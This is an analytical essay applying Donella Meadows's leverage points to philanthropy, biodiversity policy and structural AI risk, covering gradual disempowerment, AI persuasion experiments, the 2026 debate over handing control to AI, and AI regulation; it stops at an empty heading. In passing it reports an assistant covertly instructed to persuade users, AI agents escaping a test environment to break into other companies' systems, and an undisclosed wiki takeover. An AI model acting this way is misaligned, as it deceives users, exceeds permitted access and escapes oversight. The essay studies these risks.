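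Chan and colleagues kept Meadows's term but dropped her ranking. They argue that all the items on their lists seem necessary, so ranking them is neither possible nor needed. They also doubt that her categories suit societies, in which people have competing purposes, or adaptive management, in which decisions do not simply follow from rules or feedback loops. They acknowledge that there is "no objective way to categorize or verify levers and leverage points", and that other experts might have produced different lists.

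They also treat values more cautiously than calls for a new worldview do. They think many people already feel responsible for nature but lack the infrastructure and institutions to act on it. In their hypothetical example, change starts with an incentive, a payment scheme that lets people and companies offset the damage they cause. The practice becomes normal, support for new laws follows, and beliefs about the good life change later.

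A second assessment, which IPBES's *Transformative Change Assessment* describes as three years' work by 101 experts from 42 countries, followed in December 2024. The summary, IPBES's *The thematic assessment report on the underlying causes of biodiversity loss* (2025), recommends five strategies:

- conserve and restore places that matter to both people and nature
- change the sectors most responsible for nature's decline
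- transform economic and financial systems
- make governance more inclusive, integrated and accountable
- shift views and values so that people recognise their connection with nature

The assessment, which O'Brien co-chaired, divides change into views, structures and practices, much like her three spheres. Change can start in any of them but has to spread to all three. Outlook Business' *What Strategies Can Be Adopted to Advance Transformative Change for Global Sustainability* quotes O'Brien's argument that most conservation has aimed to reform systems rather than transform them, and has failed to halt nature's decline. But the failure of reforms doesn't show that transformation would work.

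### From a lever to a treaty target

Subsidy reform, which belongs to the first lever, incentives, is the easiest of the 2019 assessment's recommendations to trace into a treaty process. In December 2022, governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. The convention's executive secretary, Astrid Schomaker, writes in a statement accompanying the IPBES summary that the 2019 assessment was part of the framework's scientific basis.

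Target 18 of the framework commits governments to identify by 2025 the subsidies that harm nature, and to cut them by $500 billion a year by 2030. Earth Track's *Protecting Nature by Reforming Environmentally Harmful Subsidies* (2024) calls this the first quantitative goal for reducing such subsidies. BIOFIN's *Four countries pioneering measures to tackle harmful subsidies* (2026) puts their total at $500 billion a year or more. The target would end all of these subsidies if they total $500 billion, but only a quarter of them if they total $2 trillion.

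Some countries have turned the target into national commitments. According to the compilation *Target 18*, Spain promised to reform, redirect or end half of the harmful subsidies it identified by 2025, and Brazil promised to identify and rank its own by 2026. But 84% of countries missed the 2025 deadline for identifying them, according to Carbon Brief's *84% of nations miss deadline to identify 'nature-harming' subsidies by 2025*. Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature* reported that a wider review in 2026 found none of the framework's targets on a fully positive course.

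The language of leverage points deserves only limited credit for Target 18. Governments had already promised to deal with harmful subsidies in the convention's previous set of targets, for 2020, and Chan and colleagues note that they did little about it. The 2019 assessment may have helped to sustain demand for action, but the record shows only that it contributed to the framework's scientific basis, not that it produced this target.

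The recommendation is also shallow in the four-realm scheme. Meadows puts subsidies among the numbers at the bottom of her list. In the article that Nonprofit Quarterly reprinted, she also mentions removing harmful subsidies as a way to strengthen a balancing loop, because prices then reflect true costs, but balancing loops are shallow in the scheme too. Chan and colleagues would answer that subsidies shape whole industries, so reforming them on a large scale changes more than a number.

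The 2024 assessment came too late to influence the 2022 framework, and it is hard to find a law or budget that follows from it. In Scotland, the ideas have entered official advice. *Transformative Changes for Sustainability* (Nelson, 2025), a report written for the Scottish Government's environment strategy, includes a table of "deep leverage points". Some of its proposals, such as legal rights for nature and support for community land ownership, are specific enough to become law, but others, such as "reimagine economies", would need much more work before a minister could put them in a budget. The report states that it does not represent the government's official opinion.

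### The charge of rhetoric

A critic could argue that "deep" change attracts funders and panels because nobody can check whether it has happened. Kania and colleagues write that without work on mental models, changes at the other levels will be "temporary or incomplete" at best. Almost every social reform is incomplete, so almost any outcome fits this prediction. They also say observers can infer a change in mental models only from visible changes, such as new policies. Supporters of a policy can therefore infer that beliefs changed if it lasts and that they didn't if it fails.

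Their account of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance to millions of Americans, has this problem. They argue that the law remained at risk because its supporters had not changed how the public thinks about who deserves health care. Yet they attribute its survival of repeal attempts to advocates who valued what it had achieved, so on this reading its survival supports their view, as repeal would have.

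Funders can also easily claim to work at deep leverage points. Collective Impact Forum's *The Water of Systems Change Action Learning Exercise* takes participants through the six conditions, first in the outside world and then within themselves and their organisation. A foundation can do this in a workshop and rewrite its strategy without changing any grants, whereas a ten-year commitment or a transfer of grantmaking power requires it to spend money or give up control.

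The most serious part of the charge is that a diagnosis can be mistaken for a plan. "Transform economic and financial systems" describes a result, whereas a plan would specify who should change which rule, by when, at what cost and against whose opposition. Target 18 at least has an amount and a date, so observers can tell that governments are behind. They couldn't tell with a target to shift views and values unless it came with a measure. Leaders therefore run less risk of visible failure when they endorse the most ambitious recommendations than when they endorse modest ones.

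### The defence

Even if the ranking is wrong, the frameworks can help people notice options they would otherwise miss. A foundation that thinks only about programmes might have paid for more shelters in Los Angeles without asking why the city and county never spoke. Chan and colleagues similarly draw attention to who takes part in making policy. They cite the global tobacco treaty, which requires governments to keep tobacco companies out of decisions about tobacco control, as a possible model for other industries.

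Defenders can also argue that slow changes look like failures if funders judge them too soon. In 1996 Namibia passed a law that let communities manage the wildlife on their land. Chan and colleagues report that there were only 4 community conservancies two years later, in 1998, but 86 in 2019, and that wildlife recovered.

Suppose a foundation can pay for either a service that helps 1,000 people a year for three years or a campaign to change a rule. The campaign has a 30% chance of success, and the new rule would help 2,000 people a year from the seventh year on. After three years the service has helped 3,000 people and the campaign has helped nobody, so the service would always look better in a three-year review. From the seventh year, the campaign's expected total grows by 600 people a year. It equals the service's total after 11 years and is twice as large after 16.

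But patience can also lead funders to keep supporting an idea that has failed. Stachowiak and colleagues found it hard to tell whether the initiatives without measurable improvements needed more time or were not working. The argument for patience is therefore convincing only if funders say in advance what should have happened by the third, sixth and tenth year, and what result would make them stop.

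### Evidence that would favour each side

Researchers could use grant records to test whether the vocabulary changes funders' decisions. US foundations list their grants in public tax filings, so researchers could compare foundations before and after they adopted a systems-change framework with similar foundations that did not adopt one over the same period. If grant length, recipients and purposes changed no more among the adopters, the charge that the language is rhetoric would be largely right about funders. Longer grants, or more money for groups that work on rules and power, would be evidence against that charge, but would not show whether the new grants achieved more.

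The claim about mental models needs a different test. Researchers could take 100 policy victories like those in California and survey the beliefs of residents and officials when each policy passed. Ten years later, they would check which policies were still in force. After allowing for how popular each policy was at the start, the results would support Kania and colleagues if policies lasted longer where beliefs had changed, and the claim would be wrong if they lasted as long elsewhere. Researchers would need the surveys because inferring beliefs from the policies would assume that the claim is true.

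To evaluate collective impact, researchers need outcomes that don't depend on participants' opinions. NNSI's *Networks that Create a Social Impact* uses school districts' reading results and graduation rates, and separates the effects of local networks from changes that also affected other communities in the state.

The best evidence that an international assessment had an effect would be a decision that officials can trace to one of its recommendations, followed by a change in spending. Under Target 18, harmful subsidies would have to fall faster after 2022 than before, especially in countries that had identified theirs. If they don't, the assessment will have contributed only to better wording than that of the target governments failed to meet by 2020.

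## AI systems in positions of high leverage

Foundations and international panels use leverage points to decide where people should intervene. Who is able to intervene may change as companies and governments give more work to AI systems.

### Structural risk and gradual disempowerment

AI can do harm in at least three ways, according to a classification by Zwetsloot and Dafoe that Bales (2025) uses in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. In misuse, someone uses AI to do harm on purpose, for example by launching a cyberattack. In an accident, a system fails, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Structural AI risk, which Bales calls systemic harm, comes from many people and organisations each changing what they do, so there is no single culprit or moment when things go wrong. For example, if every company in an industry replaces some of its staff with AI, wages may fall across the country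 even though no company intended this.

Gradual disempowerment is a structural risk that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. They argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Two things now keep institutions roughly in line with what people want. One is explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, which comes from institutions' need for people. An army needs soldiers who will obey, a company needs workers who turn up, and a government needs taxpayers who earn enough to pay, so none of them can neglect these people for long, even where the law allows it.

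In Meadows's terms, implicit alignment works through balancing loops (number 8 on her list). A government that neglects its people collects less tax and meets more resistance, which gives it a reason to change course. If AI can do the people's work, the government loses less by neglecting them, and the loop weakens even without a change in the law. Competition speeds this up, because a company that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply may lose business to one that uses AI instead.

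*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, since disruption alone may stop them from achieving their goals. People can also lose control at one level while keeping it at a higher one.

### The argument from positions

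Meadows called leverage points "points of power". Combining her list with the research on disempowerment gives the following argument:

1. Some positions steer a society far more than others.
2. Companies, governments and ordinary users are putting AI systems in those positions.
3. People control their society only while they can act effectively from those positions.
4. People can therefore lose control without any takeover by AI.

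Nobody seems to have published the argument that AI systems are coming to occupy the places on Meadows's list. The closest is an essay by s1m0n, *From Intelligence to Wisdom*, which uses the list to sort proposals for making AI safer.

The argument requires only that some positions have much more leverage than others, and few people would deny that a finance minister has more influence over an economy than a shopkeeper. It doesn't depend on Meadows's exact order, which the evidence supports poorly.

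But evidence that AI systems are present in these positions does not establish the conclusion, because people and AI systems can share a position. A minister who asks an AI system for advice is still the minister. The conclusion follows only if AI systems also displace people from these positions, or leave them there without the ability to act.

### Information, rules and self-organisation

AI's presence is easiest to show in information flows (number 6). *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, cites a 2025 figure of more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. Like newspapers and search engines, assistants affect which facts reach people and in what form. The study found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions that involved users' values, and users appeared to follow these scripts word for word. Some users treated the assistant as an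 authority. In the study's feedback data, conversations that could disempower people became more common over time, but the researchers could not tell why.

Few people seem to use assistants for political decisions. The AI company Anthropic analyzed 250,000 American conversations with its assistant, Claude, from late September 2026, a few weeks before national elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, users asked for advice on how to vote.

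There is less evidence about rules (number 5). In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on stolen water meters without knowing that a councillor had used ChatGPT to write it. The council could have rejected or amended the text, and can still repeal it, so ChatGPT drafted a rule but did not gain the power to make one. Most other claims about AI and rules are predictions. For example, The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported that Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry largely accepts a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies.

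AI development shows signs of self-organisation (number 4), a system's power to change its own structure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026 and was speeding up development of the next model. If each model helps to build a better one, this is also a reinforcing loop.

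Code is only the raw material for self-organisation, which also needs a way to test variations and select among them. The 90% figure doesn't show who decides what to build, which versions to keep or whether to release the result. People still control how the system changes if they make those decisions and understand the options, but they may have very little control if other AI systems do most of the testing and selecting. The share of decisions that people make would be a better measure than the share of code.

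### Can AI change what people believe?

An AI system that could change a society's goals and beliefs would act at the top of Meadows's list. Two large studies from 2026 measured how well AI persuades people, and their results seem at first to conflict.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters raised agreement by about 8 points and AI by about 13. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed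 but did not close the gap.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When AI was limited to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its success depended on the number of factual claims it made, whether or not they were accurate, and people mostly could not tell which were false.

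In a further experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence. AI's effect on donations was undetectable about four and a half months later. Its effect on policy views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but even that was more than the human persuaders achieved.

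All these people had agreed to talk to a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant, and 3,160 registered voters in three US states spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of them also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

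| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, although the effect on the broader measure of attitudes was statistically significant.

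Covert persuasion failed partly because it rarely happened. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's assistant, but 40% of the group still never saw the subject mentioned. A passing mention also appears to be much weaker than a sustained argument. Velez and colleagues estimate that covert persuasion moved even the people it reached by only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

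The studies are therefore compatible, because AI is very persuasive in conversations that people seldom have. If 5% of voters had an open conversation that moved support by 21 points, overall support would change by about 1 point, the same as after eight weeks of covertly persuading everyone. A company that wanted a larger effect could make its assistant raise politics more often, but people would be more likely to notice. Even under the restrained instructions in the experiment, users rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

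The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and did not train the model to be more persuasive. But they chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views, so covert persuasion would probably be less effective on abortion or immigration.

Neither study tests paradigms. Someone can change their opinion on basic income without questioning any deeper belief about work or money. Both studies also measured deliberate persuasion, but if most people's assistants shared the same unstated assumptions, those assumptions might spread without anyone intending it. An eight-week experiment would be unlikely to detect this, and it would become harder to study once almost everyone used an assistant, because few people would be left for comparison.

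### Holding a position is not controlling it

In the covert persuasion experiment, the assistant was in a position to influence users, but Velez and colleagues decided what it argued for. Companies likewise decide what their commercial assistants argue for, to the extent that they can control them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive AI could tilt political contests by choosing which positions their models argue for. Most people would then lose influence, while others would gain it. Bales treats this kind of concentration of power as a different danger from the disempowerment of humanity as a whole.

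People can also have formal control of an AI system without being able to exercise it. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. If AI systems submit 400 changes to a program each day and an engineer has eight hours to approve them, the engineer has 72 seconds for each change. The engineer still makes the decision, but the sensing step has failed, so approval means little. Job titles and the share of code written by AI are therefore not enough to determine whether people or AI systems control a position.

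A related objection is that people can take back what they delegate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Voters do this with governments, and shareholders with managers. Some accounts of gradual disempowerment seem to assume that people will not try to take back what they have delegated. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and describes another in which AI systems run society and people do not challenge them. Public opinion in 2026 suggests that people would object. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, for example, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

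The right to revoke a delegation is of little use, however, without the ability to do the work some other way, which depends on a stock of trained people. Suppose a tax office replaces its 1,000 inspectors with AI and stops training new ones, and each year 10% of those who could still return retire or forget the job. After seven years, fewer than half could return, and after fifteen, about 200 could. The office would still have the legal right to dismiss the AI system, but using that right would become harder every year. Competition adds to the difficulty, since a company that goes back to human staff while its rivals keep using AI may go out of business.

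So the ability to revoke an AI system's authority is a good reply to the claim that any delegation to AI is a loss of control, but a weaker reply to concerns about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose the means to revoke it. How fast they lose those means is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a great deal between a tax office and an army.

### The dispute of November 2026

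In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public over whether people should hand decisions to AI at all. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Supporters of handing over such decisions compare them to driving, arguing that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are clearly safer.

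Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI later proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Ball thinks many people in the industry expect a handover without wanting one, and calls it a "consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable".

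Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. Amodei said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that the Axios report had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that Amodei's support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from his own writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

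The companies differ less than their statements suggest if we judge a system's purpose by what it does, as Meadows proposed. All of them, including Amodei's, sell systems that do increasingly complex work with less human involvement. Amodei made a similar point when he accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, because an AI system that drives a car has no say over transport law. But it doesn't address the structural argument, in which no one decides to let AI govern. People hand over one task after another, each for a good reason, until they can no longer do much about the result. Amodei recognises one case of this himself, warning that AI could improve faster than people can control or adapt to it if AI systems build their successors with too little human supervision.

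### When ordinary jobs matter more

Replacing a clerk with an AI system that does exactly the same work would rank at number 12 on Meadows's list, like any other change of staff. But the AI system does not vote, strike, pay income tax or depend on a wage. Implicit alignment comes from human workers doing these things rather than from the work itself.

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $70 billion from taxes on wages and $30 billion from taxes on companies. AI then replaces half of all paid work, and taxes on the companies' higher profits keep the total at $100 billion, but only $35 billion now comes from wages. If discontented workers cut their output and earnings by a tenth, the government loses $3.5 billion, when before it would have lost $7 billion. Its financial reason to keep them content is half as strong, even though no AI system has written a law, advised a minister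 or changed anyone's beliefs.

This is a serious problem for the argument from positions. Someone who used Meadows's list to decide where to look for disempowerment would watch parliaments, AI laboratories and the media, and might overlook wages and employment. Bales notes that these could fall especially far if AI and robots can replace all human labour at a reasonable cost, which would affect nearly every institution at once.

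In the list's defense, mass replacement falls under Meadows's exception for low-ranked changes that set off something higher, because it weakens balancing loops. But those loops are only at number 8, which the four-realm scheme still counts as shallow. The list is more useful here as a set of places to check than as a ranking. For implicit alignment, one figure to check would be the share of a government's revenue that comes from people's work.

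## Interventions on structural AI risk, sorted by leverage

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no one had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Since then, three US states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and AI companies have proposed limits on how far and how fast they improve these models. A few researchers have also applied Meadows's list, or similar ideas, to AI.

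### From categories to actions

*Five Ps* (Nabavi and Browne, 2022) is the most direct application and came before the recent laws. It groups the twelve places to intervene into four zones, parameter, process, pathway and purpose, which match the realms of parameters, feedbacks, design and intent. The fifth P is the problem, because how people frame it affects which zone they look in. For example, if a model misclassifies people, its developers may adjust its settings, or they may ask why it classifies people at all.

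Nabavi and Browne's main example is a social media company whose AI spreads misinformation. The company could adjust the algorithm (parameter), bring more varied people into the development team (process), set up an ethics review board (pathway), or stop trying to maximise engagement (purpose). They argue that adjusting the algorithm will have no direct effect on misinformation if the business model is based only on engagement. This seems too strong, because the company could show false posts to fewer people without changing its purpose, though it would have a reason to stop if engagement fell.

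Nabavi and Browne also claim that most work on responsible AI stays in the shallow zones, but they did not count how much of it does. For planning, they offer questions such as who makes the rules and who will lose. These could widen a discussion, but they don't help a company decide what to do first. Nabavi and Browne doubt that a for-profit company would support changes that reduce its revenue, so it is unclear who would change its purpose.

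*Decoding the Black Box* (Tallam, 2025) names three leverage points for governing AI: openness about data, involving a wider range of people, and regular audits. Tallam expects them to have a large effect with minimal disruption, but Meadows warned that people resist change most at the strongest leverage points. Tallam does not rank the three or estimate what each would achieve.

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) traces structural risk to trust, power and incentives, at every level from one person to the whole world, and proposes an index to track it. The index would measure how fast AI spreads, how deeply companies and armies build it into their work, how well governments and companies regulate it, and how much people depend on it. Analysts would convert these measures to a common scale and combine them, and could then use the results to set up simulations in which companies and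 states react to each other.

Kilian recommends measures including keeping AI out of nuclear command, building shut-off mechanisms for autonomous systems, and pausing development at chosen milestones instead of stopping it altogether. But Kilian has not calculated the index or run the simulations, so the recommendations rest on general reasoning about safety. The framework doesn't show whether a pause would achieve more than a shut-off mechanism. A single total could also mislead. If dependence on AI worsened by 30 points while regulation improved by 30, the total would stay the same, though people might be much less able to do without AI.

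A good predictor of a problem is not necessarily a good place to intervene. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) draws on research into why engineering students drop out. First-semester grades predicted dropout well but mostly reflected students' preparation before university, which the university could not change. The university's own rule on keeping regular student status caused additional harm.

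Paz wants regulators to simulate how companies will respond to a rule before adopting it. A company might, for instance, split a high-risk system into components so that none meets the legal definition. Paz calls the proposal an "architectural template" and leaves the duties and their enforcement to others. The proposal would look for leverage points partly by measuring bottlenecks and concentration in a network of AI systems and companies. That risks the same errors that Crielaard and colleagues found in centrality measures.

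### Laws and proposals in the four realms

The position of each measure in this table on Meadows's list is a judgement made for this comparison, and other people could reasonably sort the measures differently.

| Realm | Measure | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Fines of up to $1 million and a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue (California and New York) | The cost of breaking a rule and the number of companies it covers |
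| Feedbacks | Yearly independent audits from 2028 (Illinois) | The balancing loop that detects and corrects unsafe practices |
| Feedbacks | Limits on AI capability (OpenAI's proposal) | The reinforcing loop in which AI helps to build better AI |
| Design | Reports of serious incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York), and protection for whistleblowers (California) | Who learns about dangers |
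| Design | Decisions about who sets the limits | The power to change the rules |
| Intent | Anthropic's constitution for its models, and OpenAI's stated aim of human empowerment | What a model or a company works towards |

The four-realm scheme oddly classifies an incident report as a deep intervention, because it is an information flow, and a limit on a whole industry's progress as a shallow one, because it acts on a feedback loop.

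The fines look weak, as Meadows would expect of a parameter. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A fine of 4% of revenue would be $2 billion, so the size of the parameter matters again, and so does making it proportional, as Arnold recommended for fishing quotas.

Another parameter, the computing threshold, could decide whether some of the rules apply at all. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less than this in a single training run, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models were the most capable of their time. They may still be covered, because California also counts later training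 towards the total. But as developers learn to do more with less computing power, a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant for.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit is a detector in a balancing loop, so its delay matters. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's published data include unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Between annual audits, developers could replace the audited model several times.

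Incident reports are faster, and there is some evidence that governments need them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose it. But such an incident may not count under California's law, which focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

Such a law is even less suited to structural risk, which may never produce an incident. If companies gradually replace half of a country's workers, wages and tax revenue change, but there is no failure to report. Whistleblowers face the same difficulty, since an employee can expose a hidden danger but not a trend everyone can already see.

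Legislatures formally hold the power to change the rules (number 4 on Meadows's list), but AI companies strongly influence what legislatures consider. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic published similar proposals for regulation within five weeks. These executives understand the technology better than most legislators, and they have an interest in rules that their own companies can easily meet.

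One intervention at the level of intent is the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its general-access Claude models. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight. The constitution also addresses part of the structural problem. People who seize power illegitimately have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse, and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to serve as a similar check. This would replace a balancing loop that AI might otherwise remove, but only if the training works, and only where people use Claude, since a rival developer could sell a model that obeys.

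OpenAI proposes that the goal of AI in general should be to "maximize human empowerment". In the same document, it says that competition drives progress and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Those considerations favour speed, and the goal doesn't settle what OpenAI or a government should do when speed and human empowerment conflict. A government that adopted the goal would also need a way to measure empowerment.

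### The proposed limit and its yardstick

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI set out two principles on 30 November 2026. OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and for developers to pass each threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on the limits, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

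Eight days earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next word as someone choosing between eight equally likely words, so lower is better.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. Mowshowitz also quotes a researcher at METR, which tests AI models, who doubts that perplexity is exactly right. The researcher still prefers it to computing power as a measure, because much recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

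Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on this one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

First, perplexity misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining result, but Anthropic's internal capability score is 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. GPT-4.5 did better than o3 on pretraining but has a capability score of 137, compared with 149 for o3. The limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

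Kaplan also thinks developers could easily evade the limit by training a model in a way that worsens its measured result without making it less capable. If a limit applies only to pretraining, companies will probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

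All of Kaplan's objections concern the detector, one of the three parts of a balancing loop. The last objection is the most serious because it means the limit could push the system the wrong way, as Forrester feared. Kaplan would also track models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. This would make evasion harder, but companies would have to agree on four measures instead of one.

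The response is also weak. In Kaplan's account of Pachocki's idea, each lab would adopt the limits and promise not to cross them, so the company that most wants to continue would decide whether it had to stop. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes dismissed OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair for now because the principles contain no figures, but published numerical limits would at least let outsiders see when a company had broken its promise.

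### Slowing growth or strengthening the brakes

Meadows ranked slowing a reinforcing loop (number 7) above strengthening a balancing one (number 8). AI development is a good test of this ranking because AI already helps to develop AI, which makes it a reinforcing loop. Fortune reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 AI-agent workdays for each human workday. This shows that the loop exists but not how strong it is, because an agent may achieve much less in a workday than a person does.

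Suppose AI capability starts at 1 and doubles every year. People can safely oversee AI up to level 4, and safety research raises that limit by 1 a year.

| Policy | When capability overtakes oversight | Capability at that point |
|---|---|---|
| No change | After 2.8 years | 6.8 |
| Twice as much progress in safety each year | After 3.4 years | 10.9 |
| Capability doubles every two years | After 6.9 years | 10.9 |

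If people judge the policies by date, slowing growth looks twice as good as the other policy, which supports Meadows. But both policies let people reach the same level of capability safely, because halving the pace of growth gives safety research twice as long at each level. Slowing growth is therefore better only if the extra years are worth having.

Slowdowns in AI development are valuable for anything that takes calendar time, such as passing a law or retraining workers. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into two other companies' systems, Altman said developers may have to pace AI to give society time to harden against its new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

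A delay of years also postpones the benefits of AI. According to Pachocki, quoted in Willison (2026), the strongest argument for speed is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI. Pachocki adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

The example also assumes that safety research continues at the same rate when AI slows down. If AI systems do much of that research, as OpenAI intends, slowing AI may also slow safety research. In the extreme case, where oversight improves only when models do, a slower pace would delay the point at which capability overtakes oversight, as Meadows's rule predicts, but would not raise the level of capability that people can safely reach.

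### Incident reporting compared with a pace limit

Nobody has measured how much either incident reporting or a pace limit would reduce structural AI risk. The figures below are assumptions for a ten-year period, with a range in brackets. Reporting has a small effect because most structural harm produces no incident. The pace limit, if it works, also delays AI's benefits.

| | Incident reporting | Agreed pace limit |
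|---|---|---|
| Chance that it works | 70% (50–90%) | 10% (2–30%) |
| Share of the risk it removes if it works | 2% (1–5%) | 30% (10–60%) |
| Cost of setting up and running it | $0.2 billion (0.1–0.5) | $0.2 billion |
| Cost of delayed benefits if it works | None | $100 billion (10–1,000) |
| Expected share of the risk removed | 1.4% (0.5–4.5%) | 3% (0.2–18%) |
| Expected cost | $0.2 billion | $10.2 billion |
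| Expected reduction per $1 billion | 7% | 0.3% |

Incident reporting has about 24 times the expected leverage of the pace limit. This result depends mainly on the assumed cost of delay. With the other figures unchanged, the pace limit would do as well as reporting only if delay cost less than about $2.3 billion. At $10 billion, the bottom of the range, the limit would remove 2.5% of the risk per $1 billion, which is better than reporting only if reporting performs near the bottom of its own range.

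The chance of success, which people argue about most, hardly affects this result. Raising it from 2% to 30% increases the pace limit's figure only from 0.27% to 0.30% per $1 billion, because most of the cost arises only if the limit works.

The chance of success matters much more for the total effect. The pace limit removes more of the risk than reporting does if its chance of success is above 4.7%, which is well inside the range. A government can also adopt both measures, so it should ask whether each is worth its cost. At the central figures, the pace limit is worth its cost if the expected loss from structural AI risk is more than $340 billion, which is roughly equivalent to a 1% chance of losing a third of a year's world output.

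The two measures may also help each other. Regulators who receive incident reports can better judge when a limit is necessary. If reporting raised the pace limit's chance of success from 10% to 12%, it would remove another 0.6% of the risk, almost half as much as reporting removes directly.

### Rivals, deadlines and reversibility

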